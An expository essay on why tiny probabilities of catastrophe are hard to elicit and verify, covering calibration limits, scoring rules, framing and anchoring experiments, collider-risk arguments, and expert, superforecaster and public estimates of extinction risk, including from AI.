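# The problem of forecasting tiny probabilities of catastrophe

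## Why very small probabilities are hard to state and to check

A forecast of catastrophe gives the probability that a disaster, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or human extinction, happens before a given date. A few of these probabilities come from calculation, as with asteroid impacts, but most come from researchers asking experts or experienced forecasters what they believe. In both cases, smaller probabilities are harder to get right and harder for anyone else to show to be wrong.

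Artificial intelligence has made the problem topical. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls the term "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, "suddenly mainstream", and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades. It also cites expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. These figures cover different outcomes and dates. Nobody has settled whether the real risk is large or tiny, and anyone who thinks it is tiny still has to estimate how small it is.

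With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, a 0.01% chance to 800,000, and a 1-in-10-million chance to 800, so a government could sensibly spend very different sums on the three. Refusing to give numbers does not avoid the problem. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to critics who would rather raise the alarm about systemic risks than estimate them, argues that these critics can hardly justify extreme caution without tacitly assuming a probability themselves. It also concedes that nobody knows how much the best forecasting methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

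Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the second figure as if it were the first and be far more careful with new technology. Stan Pinsent, commenting under Morris's post, thought the errors probably run mostly upward, since people who believe 0.000001% will often write 0.001%, but seldom the reverse. If he is right, the stated probabilities already include the extra caution.

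Elicitation is the procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number, including the wording, the answer format, the examples and any rewards. Respondents give a number from 0% to 100% in the percentage format, or the X in "a 1-in-X chance" in the 1-in-X format. The same probability can look rather different in the two formats, as 1 in 10 million and 0.00001% do. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Researchers sometimes show respondents a reference value, which is the known probability of a familiar event such as death by lightning. This helps people judge where their answer belongs on the scale, but it can also cause anchoring, in which an answer is pulled towards a number the respondent has just seen.

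The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), led by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, met these difficulties in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. Karger explains in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that participants first forecast alone, then revised their numbers in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams thought. FRI asked them about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. It also surveyed the public, whose median estimate of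 extinction risk went from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the answer format and the examples changed.

### What a clean record can show

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them. The same test takes hundreds of forecasts for events given a 1% chance, and tens of thousands for events given a 1 in 10,000 chance.

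A short derivation gives the exact scale of the problem. Suppose an event has the same chance p in each of n independent trials, and it never happens. The probability of that clean record is (1−p)^n. The largest p that still leaves the record a 5% chance solves

(1−p)^n = 0.05.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never occurs is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A hundred years without an event are therefore consistent with an annual risk as high as about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an event.

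Some tiny probabilities are easy to check. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million. That number is reliable because every resident is a trial every year, and in a country of 300 million it means about 40 deaths a year. Floods have a base rate, which is a record of how often events of that kind have happened. Human extinction has no base rate because there is only one humanity, it has not died out, and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

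A single outcome does carry a little information. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.01%, and the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the lower forecast by 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. It takes about 300 such non-events to reach 20 to 1. If the event does happen, the evidence favours the higher forecast by 100 to 1. One event can therefore discredit a very low forecast, but evidence for it builds slowly, so a person who always answers "almost impossible" will look good for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a mild version of this problem. On the 38 XPT questions whose outcomes were known by then, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

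Good forecasters may be able to carry their skill over from ordinary questions to very small probabilities, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Wright and colleagues attribute the good calibration of weather forecasters to abundant data, long practice and prompt news of the outcome, and expect poor judgment where these are missing. When events are too far off to check, they advise at least making sure that the judgments are coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. For example, if someone gives war in the next three years a lower chance than war next year, we can detect the mistake without waiting to see what happens.

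Coherence is weak evidence of accuracy, though. Wright and colleagues compare coherent forecasts to measurements from a metre rule that is really 99 cm long, which are consistent but wrong. In earlier experiments, they found no relation between people's coherence and their calibration. Coherent estimates can be especially far off when the probabilities are tiny. If a forecaster divided the estimated extinction risk from each cause, and the total, by a thousand, the parts would still add up to the total.

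### What scoring rules reward

Forecasting tournaments grade forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The two best-known proper rules treat small probabilities very differently.

The Brier rule uses the squared error. If a forecaster reports q, the loss is (1−q)² when the event happens and q² when it does not. (Many tournaments add up the error over both outcomes, which doubles every figure and changes no comparison.) Let the true probability be p. The expected loss is then p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², and subtracting what an honest report of p would have cost leaves exactly (p−q)². The logarithmic rule instead charges −ln(q) when the event happens and −ln(1−q) when it does not. Its expected extra loss is

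p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The table works through some cases.

| True probability | Reported probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000001 | 0.0006 |

Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.01% is about the same as for forecasting 51% when it is 50%. Forecasting 0.01% when the true probability is 1% is penalized equally. The penalty depends on the difference in percentage points, which is small between any two probabilities near zero. The logarithmic rule responds to ratios, so it penalizes both hundredfold errors far more than the error of forecasting 51% instead of 50%. It also penalizes understating the risk almost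 four times as much as overstating it, and the loss is infinite if a forecaster reports zero and the event happens.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for forecasts of existential risk. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then occurs, whereas the Brier penalty is finite and the forecaster can recover from it. Some scholars want to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because they consider missing a real threat much worse than overstating one. Karger and colleagues reject this, and they seem right to, because such a rule rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Policymakers can still apply as much caution as they like after they receive an honest estimate.

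But the table shows expected losses, whereas a forecaster's actual score depends on what happens. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and one person reports 1% while another reports 0.01%. In 99 cases out of 100 the event does not occur, and the second person scores better under both rules. In the remaining case, the logarithmic rule gives the second person a loss of 9.2 and the first a loss of 4.6, a difference that outweighs the second person's small gains in the other 99 cases. The corresponding Brier losses are 0.9998 and 0.98. A scoring rule can therefore correct an underestimate only if there are enough questions for some of the unlikely events to occur. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast. For still smaller probabilities, as the last two rows show, the expected penalty for an underestimate is small even under the logarithmic rule.

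Mellers and colleagues report a study in which researchers rounded more than 750,000 forecasts from geopolitical tournaments into coarser categories. Rounding superforecasters' answers into seven equal bins worsened their average Brier score by 10.4%, so the finer distinctions carried information. But the finest scale in the study had 101 steps, about one per percentage point, so the study did not test whether the same people can tell 0.01% from 0.001%.

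### Ignoring a risk and overweighting it

Even a perfect scoring rule works only if people have a stable belief to score. Morris writes that in most situations people treat a very unlikely event as though its chance were 0%, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much likelier than it is. FRI calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, because measuring a belief can change it. If the effect is real, a survey on extinction cannot simply record what respondents believed beforehand, since many had no number in mind and the question itself inflates their answers by making the event more vivid.

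The usual source for the claim is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's "Prospect Theory" (1979), which Morris cites, as do Karger and colleagues. It needs to be read with care, because it is about how people choose when they are told the probabilities. Most subjects preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, and most also preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options in each pair have the same expected value, so these subjects gave the small chance more weight than its probability. The theory represents this with a decision weight, a number that replaces the probability when a person values a gamble. For small probabilities the weight is usually larger than the probability, although people may also ignore the least likely outcomes altogether.

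A decision weight is how much a probability counts in a choice, which can differ from the probability the person believes. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may know the exact odds and still value the chance at more than its expected value. Someone who misjudges a probability believes a wrong number, and would believe it even if no choice were at stake. The evidence for misjudgment comes from other experiments, such as a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and others, reviewed by Wright and colleagues, in which lay people estimated how often various causes of death occur. Their estimates rose with the true frequencies, but overall accuracy was poor.

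People who judge a risk correctly but overreact to it make sound forecasts and need help only with their decisions, whereas people who misjudge the risk make inaccurate forecasts, which mislead anyone who relies on them. An answer of "1%" on a questionnaire does not show which has happened, or whether the respondent simply meant "hardly at all". Prospect theory therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of small probabilities elicited from people, but it does not measure how wrong they are.

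### When the small number comes from a calculation

It is tempting to escape all this by leaving people out and calculating the risk from physics or engineering. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the people come back in. Suppose that a report's authors calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. What they have really worked out is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

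P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, which here is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion, but the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

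A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The data are biomedical, so they apply only loosely to physics. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

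Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk here because the calculated probability is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. In general, doubt need not raise an estimate. The correction also matters only for such small probabilities, since it might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

The main test case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began work, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" and convert the whole Earth into it. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for ages without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. The argument took around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After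 the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was less than 1 in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still stood despite the flaw.

For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk to how confident one would have to be that the experiment was safe. The worst case was the destruction of the Earth, which would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, P(X|not A)·P(not A) must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster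 given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

The collider has since run for well over a decade. Leaving Tegmark and Bostrom's point aside, that record alone would not exclude an annual risk of 10%, by the 3/n bound. The weak point in the case is P(X|not A), for which nobody has a good value. As the strange-matter episode showed, a hole in a proof of safety does not create a danger, and a physicist who found Earth-eating black holes wildly implausible before reading any safety report could reasonably put this probability far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration, but it does establish that the assessment of the risk depended on a human judgment about a possibility that hardly anyone had tried to estimate,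 not on the tiny result of the calculation.

The argument does not rule out very small probabilities altogether. Lottery odds can be tiny and still reliable, because everyone understands the mechanism and there are millions of tickets to check it against. Independent arguments also help, since the conclusion can be wrong only if all of them fail. The later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider made three such arguments in sequence. The black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge that would make them show up in the effects of cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars show that they must grow too slowly to matter.

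Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If their reasoning had a 90% chance of being wrong, in which case the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

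## Experiments that change how the question is asked

Researchers can measure the error in the public's estimates of annual deaths from botulism or heart disease by comparing them with official statistics. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so experiments on ordinary causes of death are the best available guide to how far the wording of a question can move an answer, and in which direction.

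### Estimating known causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 people, mostly recruited through a University of Oregon newspaper, to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a guide, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates for six causes. A few enormous answers affect a geometric mean much less than an ordinary average.

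| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate with the 50,000 figure | Estimate with the 1,000 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups tended to overestimate the rare causes and underestimate the common ones. Overestimates gave way to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year in the group given the high figure and, less clearly, at about 250 in the other. Botulism killed about 1 American in 100 million each year, but the higher of the two groups' estimates implies about 1 in 540,000.

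The group given the high figure made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which Lichtenstein and colleagues think may be due to anchoring. But the two figures differed by a factor of 50, while the groups' estimates differed by at most about fivefold, for poisoning by vitamins, and hardly at all for heart disease. The low figure didn't make people more accurate in general, since it brought their estimates closer to the truth for botulism but further from it for diabetes.

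In another of the experiments, students judged how many times more common one English word is than another. The true ratios went up to about 6,000 to 1, and the students did not underestimate the large ones. With causes of death, people tended to underestimate any ratio above about 50 to 1. The difference is evidence against the idea that people just dislike writing very large or very small numbers. They can use big numbers for things they meet every day, but they have much less information about botulism, and still less about the end of humanity.

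People also made errors particular to certain causes of death, such as overestimating deaths from tornadoes and floods even allowing for the general pattern. Lichtenstein and colleagues connected this with news coverage. The local newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. Pachur (2024) takes a different view, summed up in the subtitle of *The perception of dramatic risks*, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". Warning people about their errors does not seem to help much. In the 1978 study, participants who heard about the suspected causes of their errors could not correct for them.

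### The same risk in four formats

In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote the 1978 study, and Donald MacGregor published a more direct test of answer formats. They asked 158 people how deadly 20 conditions are for those who have them. Each person answered one of four versions of the question, and simple arithmetic can convert the answers to any version into a death rate. The table shows the average answers for three conditions, converted to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

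| What people estimated | Influenza | Diabetes | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 393 | 487 | 10,889 |
| Number of deaths, given the number affected | 6 | 101 | 10,475 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 52 | 160 |
| Number of survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 5,666 | 21,749 |
| Official statistics | 6 | 800 | 37,500 |

For cancer, the highest estimate was about 136 times the lowest. The last version produced overestimates for 83% of the conditions, while asking for survivors per death produced underestimates for 85% of them. A researcher who used only one of these versions would have reported that the public either exaggerates these dangers or underestimates them, depending on the version. Yet people ranked the conditions in much the same order whichever version they got, and that order was close to the official one. A second experiment with 234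 people and ten of the conditions gave the same pattern.

Asking for survivors per death is almost the same as the 1-in-X format, because 624 survivors for each death means a 1-in-625 chance of dying. This version produced the lowest estimates overall. Its estimates for the three least deadly conditions (dental problems, influenza and mumps) were closer to the truth than those from asking for deaths per 100,000, but its estimate for cancer was too low by a factor of more than 200. Its advantage therefore depended on the risk being small, and people disagree about whether the risk of extinction is small.

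Fischhoff and MacGregor could not fully explain the differences. A reluctance to write large numbers doesn't account for them, because deaths per 100,000 and survivors per death call for numbers of similar size, yet people erred in opposite directions. They left two possibilities open. People may hold one belief about how deadly a disease is and distort it when converting it into an unfamiliar form. Or they may know separate, loosely connected things about deaths and survivors, in which case no single belief lies behind the four answers. The second possibility is more troubling for surveys on extinction, because there would be no definite belief for a better format to recover.

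### A pull towards 50%

People also tend to overestimate small population shares and underestimate large ones. In YouGov polls in January 2022, Americans guessed what percentage of adults belong to various groups. On average, they guessed that 21% are transgender (the true figure is about 1%), 30% are vegetarian (about 5%) and 76% own a smartphone (85%). *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025), a blog post by a former mathematical psychologist, reanalyses the results. It argues that hardly anyone really believes the 21% figure, and that people know transgender adults are rarer than vegetarians but are bad at turning that knowledge into a percentage.

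One way to describe the pull uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. They are 0 at 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −9.2 at 1 in 10,000. Suppose a person's answer q keeps only a fraction λ of the true log-odds:

ln(q/(1−q)) = λ·ln(p/(1−p)).

If λ is one half, the answer lies halfway between the truth and 50% on this scale, and the reported odds are the square root of the true odds. A true 10% then becomes 25%, a true 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1%, and a true 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 1,000. The overstatement grows from a factor of 2.5 at 10% to a factor of about 1,000 at 1 in a million. The median guess in YouGov's survey for the share of adults who are transgender was 12%, a little more than halfway from 1% to 50% in log-odds.

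Random guessing can produce some of these high estimates. *Some notes on probability judgement* simulates a population in which half the people know the right answer and the rest pick a number between 0% and 100% at random. If the truth is 1%, the average answer is about 25%, because a random guess can be too high by much more than it can be too low. But as long as fewer than half are guessing, the median stays at about 1%. The XPT's headline figures are medians, so a minority of random guessers cannot explain them.

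Estimating a share of a population, however, differs from estimating the chance of an event. People meet vegetarians and smartphone owners and could in principle count them, whereas extinction by 2100 will either happen or not. Someone who writes "50%" for an event may also mean "I have no idea". The log-odds model shows how a tiny probability could become an estimate of a few percent, but the YouGov data do not show that people make this error when they forecast disasters.

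### The public's two answers on extinction

FRI's public survey covered 912 college graduates. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, a co-author of FRI's write-ups. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this raised the question of whether FRI had learned anything by asking the specialists.

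FRI then surveyed people from the same sample again and gave them a list of ten reference values. The list included the chance of tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now answered in the 1-in-X format. The median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

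Between the first survey and the second, the median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000. AI-caused extinction was rated 40% as likely as extinction from any cause in the first survey and 50% as likely in the second. As with Fischhoff and MacGregor's diseases, changing the question greatly changed the estimates but left the comparison between risks roughly the same, although two medians are weak evidence for a general rule.

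FRI also tried removing the lowest reference values from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then chose the lowest remaining value. He wasn't sure how to interpret these answers. The respondents might have been badly miscalibrated, or they might only have wanted to express that the risk was very low.

### What could explain the gap

Anchoring on the examples is the obvious explanation, and the people who picked the lowest value on the list are direct evidence for it. But the effect would have to be far stronger here than in the 1978 experiment, where a fiftyfold difference in the reference figure changed estimates by a factor of about five at most. It may have been stronger because FRI showed ten values instead of one, and because respondents knew even less about extinction than about botulism. Still, a factor of 750,000 is so much larger than five that something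 else probably contributed.

The percentage format could instead be causing the high estimates. It invites whole numbers, and a respondent who thinks the chance is 1 in 15 million has to write 0.0000067%. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for events with middling chances, like elections, and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. One commenter said that 0.1% feels low but "1 in a thousand" feels high, although they are equal. But awkward decimals can't fully explain the estimates, because respondents who wanted a low number without decimals could have written 1%, or even 0%, and at least half of all respondents answered 5% or more.

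Many respondents may not have had a probability in mind. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, whom a New York Times podcast asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was optimistic and wanted to err on the side of lower risk, and when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Plenty of people who call themselves worried about AI would give a lower number. If someone can answer 15% to express optimism, then a median of 5% may mean only "unlikely", and 1 in 15 million may be the same opinion from people who have just seen what very small chances look like. In that case, neither median measures a probability that the public believes. This would also explain why some respondents' answers moved with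 the bottom of the list.

The more hopeful interpretation is that the reference values corrected a mistake. FRI included them because it suspected that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that comparisons might help. The experiments on causes of death give this some support, since people overestimated very rare events, often by a factor of ten or more. But using those experiments to defend the lower answer assumes that extinction is very unlikely, and the survey was supposed to find out whether it is. In 1978, people given the low reference figure estimated deaths from botulism more accurately and deaths from diabetes less accurately, and nobody knows whether estimating extinction is more like the first case or the second.

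The log-odds model doesn't settle the matter either. If the percentage format pulls answers halfway to 50% on the log-odds scale, a reported 5% corresponds to a real belief of about 0.28%, which is 18 times lower but still about 40,000 times higher than 1 in 15 million. To turn 1 in 15 million into 5%, the pull would have to cover 82% of the distance. Some of YouGov's medians approach that. The median guess for the share of Muslims was 20% when the true share was 1%, a pull of about 70%.

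Both answers, 1 in 15 million and 5%, look odd when spread over the years to 2100. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over 78 years is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. At that rate a species would last more than a billion years on average, whereas mammal species typically last around a million. A 5% chance is about 1 in 1,500 a year, and humans could hardly have survived for about 300,000 years at that rate. Someone who believes that new technology has made this century unusually dangerous can still accept the 5%. The lower answer is harder to defend, because new technology would have to remove nearly all of the natural risk while adding almost none of its own.

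### Separating the format from the examples

FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so its results cannot show how much each mattered. It also asked people who had already answered the question, and some may have taken the second request, with its list of tiny probabilities, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) announcement disagreed about whether the 1-in-X format or the examples of very unlikely events had more effect. One offered to bet on the outcome of a follow-up study and sketched an experiment that would separate the two effects. One group would see FRI's very unlikely events written as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003% and becoming president at 0.00001%. Another would see the 1-in-X format with ordinary examples only, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying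 in a car accident. Together with FRI's two surveys, these groups would cover every combination of format and type of example.

| | No very unlikely examples | Very unlikely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage format | 5% (FRI's first survey) | proposed |
| 1-in-X format | proposed | 1 in 15 million (FRI's second survey) |

The answers will fall from left to right in both rows if the examples lower people's estimates, and from top to bottom in both columns if the format does. The examples and the format might also reinforce each other, so that neither has much effect alone. Using fresh respondents in all four groups would avoid the problem of asking the same people twice.

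In three studies of everyday hazards, estimates for the unlikely ones depended strongly on whether people answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Showing people comparison risks did not shrink that difference, but it did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. These hazards had known rates, however, and the studies do not show how the answer format or comparison risks would affect answers to a question about extinction.

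The public survey does not show how specialists would respond. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not yet tried the reference values on superforecasters or experts, and that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how to elicit low probabilities. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the change lowered the experts' median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of a thousand, far less than it lowered the public's, the median would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

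## What the answers of experts, skilled forecasters and AI models show

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. At that time, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not yet tested whether specialists are harder to sway than the public. When FRI reported on the tournament's accuracy in 2025, it still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work. But the pattern of the specialists' answers gives some indirect evidence. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, using the figures FRI announced and the breakdown by cause from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results.

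| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction, natural causes | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.004%. (FRI's question left out natural diseases.) If experts inflated every small probability, their estimate for natural causes would also have been higher than the superforecasters', and by a similar factor. Both estimates were also close to a crude base rate. If a mammal species typically lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any 78 years is about 0.008%. Both groups came within a factor of two or so of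 this figure, even though they answered in percentages, which makes such small probabilities awkward to write.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because FRI gave participants earlier published estimates where it had them, so both groups may have started from the same numbers. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction through nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. Some participants may well give high numbers whenever there is no record to check their estimates against. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

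### Scatter, round numbers and zeros

FRI's 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk spans only a factor of two. This interval measures how much the median might change with another sample of superforecasters, and individuals disagreed far more than that. Among experts and superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, a factor of roughly 400,000.

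The answers varied more as the probabilities shrank. Nearly all the AI experts put the risk by 2100 somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, whereas their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Perhaps people can roughly estimate risks in the range of ordinary percentages, but not smaller ones. Disagreement about timing would also produce this pattern, since anyone who thinks dangerous AI is thirty years away will put the risk by 2030 at almost nothing.

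Seven of the 163 people who forecast extinction from AI answered exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Ten of the 161 who forecast extinction from nuclear war did the same, eight of them superforecasters. Nobody can be completely certain that humanity will survive, so these people presumably meant that the chance was too small to bother writing down, which could mean one in 100,000 or one in 10 billion. Replacing the seven zeros in the AI forecasts with any other tiny numbers would not change the median.

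Rounding is harder to prove, but the figures for 2030 look rounded. The median forecast of the 88 superforecasters who answered was a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by that year, or exactly 1 in a million. The 16 who had best predicted other people's forecasts had the same median for 2030, although their medians for later dates were lower than the whole group's. "One in a million" is a common way of saying "practically never", and some superforecasters may have meant little more than that.

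*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. When asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median of 5%. When asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, they gave a median of 10%. The second question is narrower, so its true probability cannot be higher. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual had to be inconsistent. The means were closer, at about 16% and 19%. When many answers cluster at round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a modest shift among respondents can double the median, so a gap that size between two surveys may mean very little.

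### A disagreement that survived eight weeks of argument

Poor elicitation explains only part of the disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The median estimate was initially 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants who changed their estimates did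 not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Both groups answered the same question in the same format, and each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. In effect, they chose different base rates, and changing the answer format can't settle which one to use.

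The answers also depended a good deal on which outcome the question described. When FRI asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics thus thought this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. The two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or in human well-being.

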